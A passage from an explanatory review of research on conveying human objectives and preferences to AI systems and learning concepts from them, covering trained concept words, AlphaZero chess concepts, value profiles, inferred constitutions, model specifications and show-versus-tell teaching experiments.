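Single existing words did much worse than new ones, but long descriptions came close. The descriptions' whole deficit comes from one of the seven kinds, the frequent use of "like". Across the other six, descriptions average 92% and new words 90%. "Use the word 'like' often" would have been a good description, but the procedure failed to produce it. The model had learned a habit that it could not describe, although words for it existed. By the test with the baskets, this is tacit knowledge. All seven kinds had an English description from the start,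 because the researchers had used one to generate the training examples. The experiment shows that new words can work well, but not that anything was inexpressible without them.

A further experiment came closer to a concept without words. The researchers wanted Gemma to write answers to which another model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. English can define this property, but the definition gives little idea of how to write such an answer. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with a trained word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples. The word was trained on many more examples than that, and the researchers did not report how well a verbal description worked, so the result is mainly evidence that extensive training works better than a handful of examples.

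In the same work, Hewitt and colleagues found ordinary words that have an unexpected meaning for models, which they call "machine-only synonyms". When Gemma listed synonyms for the new word that produced one-sentence answers, it included "lack". Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same phrase cut Gemini's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. People who explain objectives to an AI system therefore risk using a familiar word that has effects no human listener would expect.

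Training a word for the model still leaves people to form the concept themselves, by seeing how the word affects many of the model's answers. They cannot learn it from reading the word's embedding.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) worked with chess players to study whether people can acquire a machine's concepts in this way. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that became far stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers searched its neural network for concepts that people might not have.

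For a given position, they compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with worse lines it had considered. A candidate concept was a pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger, or consistently weaker, along the preferred line. To check whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and tested that version on new positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the remainder because human games accounted for these patterns at least as well as AlphaZero's games did.

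Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked through puzzles in three phases. They first chose moves in positions that illustrated three or four concepts, four positions for each concept. Next they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random and gave the players no names or definitions for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

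| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts once and scores change by whole puzzles, these totals imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be unlikely to arise by chance.

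The cause of the players' improvement is less clear. No comparison group saw unrelated AlphaZero positions, so the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level search for such moves anyway. Their experiment with the weaker AlphaZero did include the comparison, and the weaker AlphaZero learned much more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random ones.

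In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, which later lets White give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. On a second puzzle for the same concept, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's plan useful but "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, and two of four afterwards. According to the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), players in the final phase often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. Some may have understood the idea but not trusted it enough to play it.

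Schut and colleagues doubt that existing words could capture these concepts, since any description will resemble ideas people already have. They still offer one in ordinary chess terms, about using an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own position and restrict the opponent's plans, but warn that it may miss much of the concept. The study had no group taught with such descriptions, so it didn't test whether words would have failed. Its results do suggest that examples can teach experts something nobody has managed to define well.

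The gap between human and machine concepts may also be narrower than Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suppose, at least in chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the program's network, although the program was not trained on human games. A player and a machine that work on the same problem may come to share many concepts without communicating.

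### Is language necessary?

LaCroix argues that linguistic communication is a necessary condition for robust value alignment, between people as well as between people and machines. His main argument has three premises:

- Aligning an AI system is a principal–agent problem, in which one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent.
- Such problems come fundamentally from missing information and not from conflicting values.
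- Language is uniquely suited to transferring information, because speakers can combine its parts to be as specific as they like.

The comparison with delegation is reasonable, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make it too. The premise about information needs more scrutiny, since the employee who went back for his laptop had all the information he needed. LaCroix supports the premise partly with a game in which the principal picks a number and both players win only if the agent guesses it. They want the same thing and can still fail, so shared values are not enough. He also cites an economic result that a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes even a self-interested agent do what she wants. As he acknowledges, this holds in an idealised model. The principal must be able to enforce the contract, and the agent must care about its rewards and penalties.

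The information missing in these problems is also often about the agent. LaCroix's examples include a job applicant who knows his skills better than the employer does, and an insured person who takes risks that the insurer can't see. Explaining the objective better would not reveal the applicant's skills or the insured person's risks. The agent could reveal them in words, but may prefer to lie if its interests conflict with the principal's, so the principal needs some way to check.

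Language plausibly conveys an objective better than observed behaviour does. LaCroix points out that behaviour is compatible with many objectives and is not always the best way to achieve them, and that asking people what they want is much faster than watching them. But the grandmasters learned things from positions that nobody had put into words, so examples may convey some information better than explanations do.

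His second argument has a similar weakness, because it supports learning objectives from examples at least as much as it supports stating them in language. He says that hand-written rules made early AI systems brittle and hand-written objectives make current ones brittle, so alignment requires a flexible way to communicate objectives. But machine learning overcame the brittleness of rules by learning from examples what people could not articulate.

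The strength of the conclusion depends on what "robust" means. LaCroix accepts that simple signals are enough to align simple values. If robust alignment means alignment of values too complex for simple signals, the claim is close to true by definition. Human evidence can't settle a stronger version, because nearly all people who cooperate in complex ways also have language. Even the grandmasters had instructions for the task and a chess vocabulary acquired over many years, so the examples added to language without replacing it. The evidence better supports LaCroix's weaker claim that language is highly valuable for aligning values.

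He doubts that current language models understand what they read, but says his argument requires only a functional grasp of language. The experiments with Gemma suggest that even a small model has some of that grasp, since it followed written descriptions about as well as specially trained words, or better, in five of seven cases.

LaCroix says explicitly that language is not sufficient, though it could still be necessary. The tourist may need the guide's words to learn that he should look for flavour, but he still has to taste a mushroom to know which flavour she means.

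## How much of people's preferences survives being written down

The grandmasters learned from positions that nobody could describe well. Most preferences are easier to describe than AlphaZero's chess, and researchers can measure how much a description leaves out. They summarize someone's past choices in a short text, which a reader, usually a language model, uses to predict choices it has not seen. If the reader predicts better from the original choices than from the text, the text has left out information that helps prediction.

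### Usable information

For each question, the reader gives every possible answer a probability. If it gives probability p to the answer the person actually chose, then

loss = −log₂ p

so a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/4 costs two. Usable information is the amount by which the average loss falls when the reader learns something about the person:

usable information = loss without it − loss with it

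Suppose the reader has to predict which of two baskets of mushrooms a villager will buy. Knowing nothing about her, it can only guess, and its loss is 1.00 bit. After seeing twenty of her earlier purchases, its loss is 0.80 bits. With a written profile based on those purchases instead, its loss is 0.86 bits. The purchases therefore provide 0.20 bits of usable information per question and the profile provides 0.14, so the profile keeps 70% of the usable information.

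That is 70% of what could be learned from her purchases, which is far from everything about her taste. A reader that is equally confident about every pair, and right as often as its confidence implies, correctly predicts 76% of her choices at a loss of 0.80 and 72% at a loss of 0.86.

The measure also depends on the reader. A record of her purchases in a language the reader doesn't know contains no usable information for it, while a translation may contain plenty. For the same reason, a summary can give a weak reader more usable information than the choices it summarizes. The bits in Marklund and colleagues' argument differ in that processing cannot add to them.

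### Profiles of individual people

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to six collections of ratings. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro some of a person's ratings and asked for a "value profile", a plain description of the values that would explain them. The reader was a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. The researchers trained separate copies of it to predict the person's other ratings from the profile, the earlier ratings themselves, demographic facts, or no information about the person. They trained on half of the people and tested on the other half.

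Four of the collections were large enough for firm conclusions: those on opinions in the United States, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgements. In all four, the profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in the ratings, and the ratings were the most useful. Demographic facts were less useful than profiles except in the opinion survey, where people's politics predicted many of their answers. Profiles and demographic facts together usually did better than either alone, so the profiles had missed some relevant information that the demographic facts contained.

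Only three of these four results are about people. The 4,500 "raters" in the collection of moral judgements are values, rights and duties, each of which the researchers treated as a separate person. Each of these raters began as a phrase, so it is not surprising that words can summarise its judgements.

For the ratings of toxic language and the opinion survey, the researchers picked eight ready-made profiles and assigned each person the one that fitted best. This predicted new ratings about as well as individual profiles did, although naming one of eight profiles takes at most three bits. Using only two profiles kept 60% of the usable information for toxic language and 51% for opinions. Preferences about hate speech and moral judgements were harder to reduce to a few profiles.

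A trained reader might attach private meanings to the words in a profile, as Gemma did with "lack". To test this, Sorensen and colleagues showed Gemini two profiles and the two predictions the reader made from them, and asked which profile went with which prediction. Gemini matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the collection, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers made the task easier by choosing pairs of profiles that led to very different predictions, but the result suggests that the reader used the words in roughly their ordinary sense.

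A model inferred each person's profile from their ratings, so the study measures how well words can summarise behaviour, not how well people can explain themselves. People's own accounts might be better, because they know how they would judge cases that their few ratings don't cover. Their accounts might also be worse, because people often don't know what influenced their ratings. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people correct a profile drafted by a model.

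### From comparisons to a constitution

Developers who train a model on a constitution, a written list of principles, start with the principles and use them to produce judgements. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, went in the other direction. They started with comparisons, in which someone had seen two answers to the same question and picked the better one. From these they looked for the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximises

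agreement(people's choices, choices of a model that has read c)

A language model proposes principles that would explain each comparison, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. It then asks a model which answer each remaining principle favours in every comparison. It drops principles that seldom apply or too often favour the answer the person rejected, and keeps the best n as the constitution. Findeis and colleagues warn that the constitution loses detail and that quite different ones can fit the same choices.

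High agreement does not prove that the constitution conveyed anything, because the model reading it already has preferences. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often without a constitution as with one. The researchers therefore reversed every label, so that the "right" answer was always the one people had rejected. In the larger of two such tests, GPT-4o matched 34% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 61% with one. The improvement must have come from the text, since GPT-4o usually chose the response people had preferred when it had no constitution.

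### Same principles, different choices

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, examined how far such a constitution determines the choices. They separated the process into proposing principles, deciding which answer each principle favours, and combining these verdicts into one choice. They ran six language models on three datasets: AlpacaEval; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions; and PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics. Each of the 18 pairings of model and dataset produced a constitution of up to 30 principles.

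The researchers then used each constitution to choose between answers in several ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and judged each pair of answers. The other methods used only the judgments made under each principle separately. The researchers also repeated every method with principles they had refined. The table gives the average share of unseen comparisons in which each method picked the same answer as the person.

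| How the principles produce a choice | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list and judges | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote of the principles | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate principle that applies decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Many small decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| A single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the model judge and the majority vote chose the same answer in only 73.4% of cases. When they disagreed, exactly one of them matched the person's choice, so the judge alone must have been right in about 15% of all cases and the vote alone in about 11%. The judge therefore had a small advantage overall.

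The reason is that a list of principles doesn't include how much each one matters. Suppose a constitution's principles are to prefer answers that are accurate, short and friendly. One answer about storing mushrooms is accurate but long and dry. Another is short and friendly but gives the wrong temperature. A reader who counts how many principles each answer satisfies chooses the second answer by two to one, while a reader who puts accuracy above the rest chooses the accurate one. Both readers have followed the constitution. In the terms of the mushroom game, a constitution gives the features and whether each is good or bad, but not the size of their weights, so the reader has to supply part of the objective.

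A model judge takes these missing weights from its own training. It can also ignore a badly worded principle or add a consideration that the list lacks. Clifford and colleagues point out that part of the measured accuracy therefore comes from the judge rather than the constitution. The reversed labels showed that this part can be large. If a judge given no principles matches 34% of the reversed labels, it would match about 66% of the originals. On a sample of the same 648 comparisons, Clifford and colleagues' judges averaged 65% with the original principles. The two studies used different models and prompts, but the principles may have added very little to the judges' accuracy on these comparisons.

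Adding explicit rules for combining the principles is difficult. A decision tree is easy to read because it checks one principle at a time. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 16,384 endpoints to reproduce a majority vote among 29 principles. A tree small enough to read has to base its decisions on a few principles, which may be why single trees did worst.

Readers also disagree about what a single principle means. When two different models both judged that an original principle applied to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time. A single model asked twice agreed with itself 81% of the time, so most of the disagreement appears even within one model, and switching models adds only about eight or nine percentage points. The weakest of the six models, GPT-5.4-nano, accounts for some of the disagreement between models. The other five agreed with one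 another 75% of the time on average, and the closest pair, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o, did so 80% of the time.

### What better wording repaired

Clifford and colleagues refined the principles by trying each one on a small sample of comparisons and discarding those that rarely applied or did badly. A model then rewrote the mediocre ones after seeing cases where they had succeeded and failed. Many of the original principles were very narrow, such as one that favoured the response with "more specific hashtags". Refined principles were broader and often included an exception, such as giving concrete details unless the user has asked for brevity. In GPT-4o's constitution for Chatbot Arena, the typical principle applied to 4% of the training comparisons before refinement and 80% afterwards.

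Refinement raised the majority vote by about four points but the model judge by only one, and the two agreed 78.4% of the time, up from 73.4%. The judge had apparently been compensating for bad principles, and it lost most of its advantage when the principles improved. The exceptions probably helped too, because a phrase like "unless the user has asked for brevity" shows which of two principles takes priority. But refinement hardly changed how often different models agreed on a principle's verdict (73%), and they agreed slightly less often on whether a principle applied (81%, down from 83%).

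A constitution may predict people's choices well without describing what they cared about. On PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini produced constitutions that matched 65.7% and 66.0% of unseen choices. The first ten principles from DeepSeek favour, among other things, answers that show understanding of the user's concern and answers that stay in character. Those from GPT-4o-mini favour answers that invite the user to say more or that include advice on cash flow. Many lists of principles can fit the same choices, just as many reward functions can share a best policy, so someone who read only one list could get the wrong idea of what people wanted.

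### Reading a published specification

AI companies also write such documents by hand. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, sets out how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave the full document to Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked whether particular responses complied with it. Any two of the models agreed about 70% of the time. Agreement among all three was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement arose because the models interpreted the same principles differently. The researchers had language models write test questions that force a choice between two values, so agreement on everyday questions is probably higher.

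Some of these differences come mainly from the judge rather than the document. *SpecEval* (2025) compared judges under specifications from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Gemini 2.0 Flash was more lenient than the other judges under nearly all conditions, and GPT-4.1 tended to be the strictest. The paper also found an agreement of only 0.15, on a similar scale, between one human annotator and one model judge, though a single pair is weak evidence.

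Zhang and colleagues also used disagreement to look for faults in the Model Spec. They compared answers from five OpenAI models and had the three judges vote on whether each answer complied. All five models failed in 0.7% of cases where their answers were similar, and in 9.7% of cases where their answers differed most. If five very different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could have satisfied them.

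Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, object that models can disagree because of their training or abilities, even when the document is clear. A real contradiction can also go unnoticed if all the models resolve it the same way. They therefore divided the Model Spec into 405 rules and had a language model check the text itself for situations in which no response could obey two rules at once. This check produced 13 candidates, of which the researchers confirmed five.

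In one case, a user pastes in code that contains a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments and wants only code in return. One rule forbids changes the user didn't ask for, and another requires code that runs. The model breaks the first rule if it fixes the error and the second if it doesn't.

The Model Spec ranks its sections by authority, which settles many conflicts and partly makes up for the missing weights. The ranking doesn't help when two rules have the same rank, and 190 of the 405 rules share the highest one. Still, the search found only five contradictions. It may have missed others, but contradictions seem unlikely to explain why careful readers disagree about three responses in ten. A more likely cause is principles that are open to interpretation, or that support different responses without stated weights. People and programs that rank answers under such a document have to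 use their own discretion, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

### Where the missing accuracy goes

A constitution may reproduce only 65% of people's choices, when guessing would reproduce 50%, because people's labels are inconsistent, the method found the wrong principles, or the reader can't use good ones. These problems may matter more than the limits of language.

Noisy labels limit how accurate any predictor can be. Suppose people click the answer they like less in 20% of comparisons, through haste or a change of mood. A perfect description with a perfect reader would match 80% of the clicks. A description that correctly predicted 75% of people's real preferences would match 65% of the clicks (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2).

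When many people contribute to one set of comparisons, genuine differences of taste have the same effect, because a single constitution can't favour both sides. AlpacaEval allows a rough check, since four people judged every pair. According to its documentation, one person's choice matches the majority of the other three about 66% of the time. Clifford and colleagues' model judges averaged 65% on these data with the original principles and 68% with the refined ones, so they predicted people's choices about as well as another person would. PRISM doesn't allow this check because no two people rated the same answers.

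The method of finding principles also matters. Refinement added four points to the majority vote, although the language was English both before and after. Choices are also ambiguous evidence, like the colleague's walk to the west stairs. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out in *From Weights to Words* that options usually differ in many ways at once.

A useful text can look worthless if it is tested only on a less capable reader. Constitutions for reversed labels helped GPT-4o, but when Findeis and colleagues gave the same constitutions to GPT-3.5-Turbo, it did no better than chance.

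One way to separate the effect of language from these other causes is to test a predictor that doesn't have to put anything into words. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained reward models, here neural networks that learn from comparisons to score answers. They used seven sets of comparisons, including PRISM and Chatbot Arena, and left out questions with objectively correct answers. They report AUC, the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of one outcome than to a randomly chosen case of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is what guessing would achieve, and 1 is perfect prediction.

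The reward models averaged 0.766. If the scores for the two outcomes follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to predicting about 70% of choices correctly. So even a network with about three billion adjustable numbers, which doesn't have to put preferences into words, gets roughly three in ten choices wrong. Putting preferences into language therefore probably doesn't account for most of the gap between 65% and 100%. With very few comparisons, a constitution can even do better than a reward model. Findeis and colleagues found that a language model with a constitution predicted choices better than a reward model trained on their small samples.

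Movva and colleagues also tested a much simpler predictor. For each set of comparisons, a program found 32 ways in which the two answers tended to differ, and GPT-5 described each in a phrase such as "uses emojis". A regression then gave each of these features a weight. The predictor's average AUC was 0.672, so it improved on guessing about two thirds as much as the reward models did, although only about four features applied to any one pair. This shows that a short list of features with explicit weights can capture much of what is predictable. It does not measure how much is lost by putting preferences into words either, because the predictor used the numerical features rather than their descriptions.

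The weights have to fit the group whose preferences are being described. Chatbot Arena users strongly preferred answers that did not refuse their requests, while the people who rated another dataset, HH-RLHF, preferred models to deflect unethical requests. A single constitution for both datasets would have to leave out a preference that matters a great deal in each.

In one of the seven sets, people had written down why they preferred an answer. A model rated 60% of these explanations as matching at least one feature present in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen absent features. People's stated reasons therefore overlap with what predicts their choices, but many explanations mention something else. Some of those people may have misjudged their own reasons, and others may have had reasons that the features don't cover.

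The experiment by Sorensen and colleagues comes closest to isolating what is lost when preferences are put into words, because it gave the same kind of reader either a person's ratings or a profile based on exactly those ratings. The loss of up to 30% is partly due to the model that wrote the profiles. Two smaller models wrote less useful profiles than Gemini did, and a better writer than Gemini might have kept more. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the unavoidable loss for that reader and those ratings.

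The 70% in that study can't be compared with the 65% in the work of Clifford and colleagues, because the 70% is a share of the improvement that examples bring and the 65% is a share of choices predicted correctly. Suppose another villager is so unpredictable that the reader's loss falls only from 1.00 to 0.980 with her purchases and to 0.986 with her profile. The profile again keeps 70% of the usable information, but the reader now predicts only 57% of her choices, compared with 72% for the first villager. Only Sorensen and colleagues trained their readers for the task, and the studies also differ in whether the text describes one person or a whole group. Converting the 65% to a share of improvement would require giving the raw comparisons to the same model judge and measuring how much better it predicts.

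## Whether explanations change what people do

A text can help a reader predict someone else's choices without changing the reader's own. To learn whether explanations change behaviour, researchers have to watch what listeners do afterwards, and preferably compare them with people who got no explanation or who learned in another way, most obviously from a demonstration.

### Telling and showing

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, paired 416 people as teachers and learners. In a game much like the one with typed feedback, learners collected coloured shapes whose values only the teacher could see. Here each object was worth 1 point or −1, and the eight kinds of object differed in colour, shape and fill. After each of ten rounds, some teachers sent chat messages, while others replayed the round as the learner watched. At the end, learners stated the value of each kind.

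The values followed a rule with one of three levels of difficulty. The simplest rule used one feature (blue is good), the intermediate one combined two (solid pink and hollow blue are good), and the hardest used all three. Learners who read messages did better than those who watched demonstrations, and the gap grew with the difficulty. According to the paper's statistical model, the readers' odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times the watchers' on the simplest rule, 2.3 times on the intermediate one and 3.6 times on the hardest. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.045).

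Sumers and colleagues attribute language's success to its ability to name the features that matter. "Solid pink" applies to every solid pink object in every later round. A demonstration involves particular objects, so the learner must infer which of their features made the teacher pick them. To test this explanation, the researchers recruited another 568 people and hid the features from some of the teachers, who could see where the good objects were but not their colour, shape or fill. This made teaching by language much worse but hardly changed teaching by demonstration. Teachers who couldn't see the features wrote messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative", which are no use to the learner in the next round.

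A teacher who couldn't see colours didn't know the rule, so she couldn't state it in any language. Demonstration still worked because she only had to collect the good objects, and the learner could see what they had in common. Learners can therefore get a rule from a teacher who doesn't know it, if they can see the features she can't.

*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) had earlier found the same weakness in language, using a similar game with values from −10 to 10 and 164 pairs of players. The table gives the learners' average final scores.

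| How the teacher taught | Teacher saw colours and shapes | Teacher saw only values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages from teachers who didn't share the learner's view didn't raise scores on average. When teacher and learner saw the same things, messages and demonstrations led to equal scores, but learners picked up different things from them. In the version where pink circles were the most valuable objects, learners who read messages tended to prefer pink circles in particular, while learners who watched demonstrations tended to prefer circles of any colour.

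People already have words for pink and circle when they play such games, which could explain why language does well. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) removed this advantage by training pairs of neural networks that had to invent their own signals. The teacher network knew the value of every colour and shape. It sent the student network either a ten-symbol message or two examples of good choices, and the student then chose among three objects.

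On sets of values that the networks had not seen in training, demonstrations worked better than messages when there were three colours and three shapes, but messages worked better with four to six of each. The number of possible sets of values grows from 36 with three of each to 518,400 with six, and two examples cover less and less of what the student has to learn.

The researchers also made the teachers less competent by training them on fewer of the possible sets. When they trained teachers on only 5% of the sets, students who received demonstrations did no better than chance, but students who received messages still did much better. In one of these runs, the teacher used only two messages, so each message carried at most one bit. The student probably learned something coarse but useful, such as which colours tend to be good.

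The result for the smallest world is weak evidence that people should demonstrate simple things. Networks that used messages did as well as the others on the sets they had trained on, but there were only about 29 sets, and the networks seem to have memorised them. People who taught the simplest rule in words did at least as well as those who demonstrated it.

### What people have learned from machines

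In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) tested whether a single line of advice from a program could improve people's play in a kitchen-management game. Players assigned virtual workers to chop, cook and plate four burgers as quickly as possible. The workers had different skills, so it was sometimes best to leave one idle until a suitable task came up.

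The program looked for a short rule that would have improved the recorded decisions of earlier players the most. It scored each decision by Q\*(s, a), the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s and then playing perfectly. It then chose the tip that maximised

average over games of Σ Q\*(s, a′)

where a′ is the tip's action if the tip applies in that situation, and otherwise the action the player took. The program therefore favoured advice about decisions that matter. A simpler program, used for comparison, favoured actions that perfect players take often.

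In the harder version of the game, 1,011 people played two rounds with a chef and then four rounds without one. The program's tip for the last four rounds was "Server should cook twice". Experienced players had most often recommended "Server should cook once", which is wrong because the fastest solution requires the server to cook two burgers. The simpler program's tip was "Sous-chef should plate twice", which is correct but applies to the end of the game, when it is too late to save much time.

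Players with the first tip needed an average of 37.1 steps in the final round, where the fewest possible was 34, and did significantly better than every other group. In that round, 19% of them played perfectly, compared with less than 1% of the other players. Players without a tip took four rounds to reach the level that this group reached in its first round with the tip. The tip about plating was correct, but it made people slower than having no tip, probably because it distracted them from the cooking.

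These tips are all instructions, not explanations. Players had just learned that the server was a slow cook, so many distrusted the best tip. One said "I ignored the tip at first" but later found it useful. The share of players who followed the tip more than doubled over the four rounds. Many of these players also began to have the server chop once, which was another part of the best policy that none of the tips covered. An instruction can evidently change parts of a person's policy that it doesn't cover, if the person has time to experiment and find out why it works.

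More people followed the wrong tip about cooking once, but players without any tip did the same thing about as often, so the tip mostly recommended what people would have done anyway. In the later journal version, *Improving Human Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025) report that the best-performing early players had recommended the same wrong tip.

The study can't show whether the improvement lasts, because the tip stayed on screen in every round that measured its effect and players did not come back later to play without it.

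In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and professionals could study its moves. Later programs, such as the freely available Leela Zero, also showed players which continuations they had considered and how they rated them. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) analysed 1.3 million moves from professionals' real games and concluded that players learned to decide as AI programs do only once they could see this reasoning as well as the moves. Decisions improved significantly among players with access to the programs but not among players without it.

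This comparison rules out a general improvement in professional play, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning. Players who could see the reasoning also had a program of their own, which they could use to analyze any position, including those from games they had just lost, so they might have improved because they practiced more. Karlsson, in an essay on the trend, doubts that the displayed reasoning is the cause. Playing more like a program also doesn't prove that a player has learned, because the player could be copying its moves during a game. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) uses a professional match in which such cheating occurred to check whether its measure of adaptation can also detect cheating. Karlsson thinks cheating is too rare to account for the trend.

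There is some evidence that players did more than copy. Shin et al. (2023) found that once programs surpassed people, moves nobody had played before became more common and more closely associated with good decisions. Still, the displayed reasoning consists of moves and ratings, so it is closer to an annotated demonstration than to a verbal explanation, like the lines of play that the chess grandmasters studied.

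Explanations of a reward function bring the question back to objectives. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed four tests of whether a person has understood one. She describes in her own words how the robot makes decisions, picks the relevant features from a list and weights them, chooses the best of several routes, and finally produces the best route she can. The score for her own route is

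1 − (best reward − her reward) / best reward

The best route through the building with the fire earns 75 points, so a visitor who earns 60 would score 0.8. A visitor who walks into the burning hallway and gets −10 would score −0.13.

The first two tests measure what she knows about the rewards, and the others measure whether she can use that knowledge. Sanneman and Shah also add all four scores with equal weight. Someone who knows every feature but plans badly could get the same total as someone who finds good routes but can't say why, so the separate scores are more informative. SPEAR's user study found this kind of difference between what people knew and what they chose.

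Sanneman and Shah expected lists of features to work better in simple settings and demonstrations to work better in complex ones, roughly the opposite of what happened in the game with coloured shapes. The difference may come from the kind of complexity involved. The shapes followed a complicated rule, but everyone had words for their features. A complex robot task may have too many features to keep in mind, or some that have no familiar name. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah found that stating the reward function directly worked well whether it had few features or many, though fuller information took more effort. They tested understanding soon after the explanation but did not measure how long it lasted.

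Robots can also use explanations to get better teaching from people. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot arm learns from demonstrations to carry a mug across a table. If the mug's distance from a laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the robot can't tell whether the teacher doesn't care about the laptop or was busy keeping the mug upright. It says it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

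Twelve people guided a real robot arm, which either gave them no guidance, showed them the movement it would currently make, or gave an explanation that named the feature it was unsure about. On a scale where the best available behaviour scores 1, the score of the reward function the robot learned rose by 0.021 after the explanation. It fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the robot showed its movement.

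Most of this gain came from how the robot used the demonstrations. After naming a feature, it gave new demonstrations more weight for that feature, on the assumption that people had concentrated on it. Without this weighting, the change after an explanation was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. People did behave differently after an explanation. They reported concentrating on the named feature and let the others vary more, but twelve participants are too few to show how much this helped.

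The researchers had told participants all four objectives and reminded them before each condition, so the explanation directed their attention rather than teaching them a new objective. Participants didn't find the task noticeably easier with the explanation, and only five of the 12 preferred it. Merker and colleagues did not test whether people kept paying attention to the feature after the robot stopped mentioning it.

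### When people understand but act differently

People who understand an accurate explanation may still choose differently from people who learned the same facts by experience. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) offered people a choice between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points, which is worth 3.2 points on average. Of those who read a description of the odds, 36% took the gamble. Others learned about the options by pressing two buttons as often as they liked before choosing, and 88% of them took it.

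People with a description seem to have given more weight to the 20% chance of getting nothing than people who had tried the buttons did. This is partly because the second group took few samples, typically about 15 in all. Someone who tries the gamble seven times has a 58% chance of seeing the bad outcome less often than its true rate, and a 21% chance of never seeing it. Similarly, an employee who has used a staircase safely for a year may take a warning about a rare danger there less seriously than a visitor who has only heard the warning, even if both remember the same odds.

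Instructions can also outweigh experience. In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) had people choose repeatedly between symbols that paid off with different probabilities, and falsely told them that a certain symbol was the best. People kept favouring that symbol even though the outcomes of their choices contradicted the instruction.

The model that fitted their choices best was a confirmation bias, in which people learn more from results that agree with the instruction and less from results that contradict it. A small calculation shows why more experience need not correct the mistake. Suppose a symbol pays off with probability p, and the person adjusts her estimate of p after every try. If a is the size of her adjustments after a payoff and b their size after a failure, the estimate settles on average at

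pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With equal adjustments, her estimate settles at p, the symbol's true payoff rate. If the symbol pays off 40% of the time but she makes twice the usual adjustment after each payoff and half the usual adjustment after each failure, her estimate settles at 73%. She would keep preferring that symbol to one that she correctly believes pays off 60% of the time.

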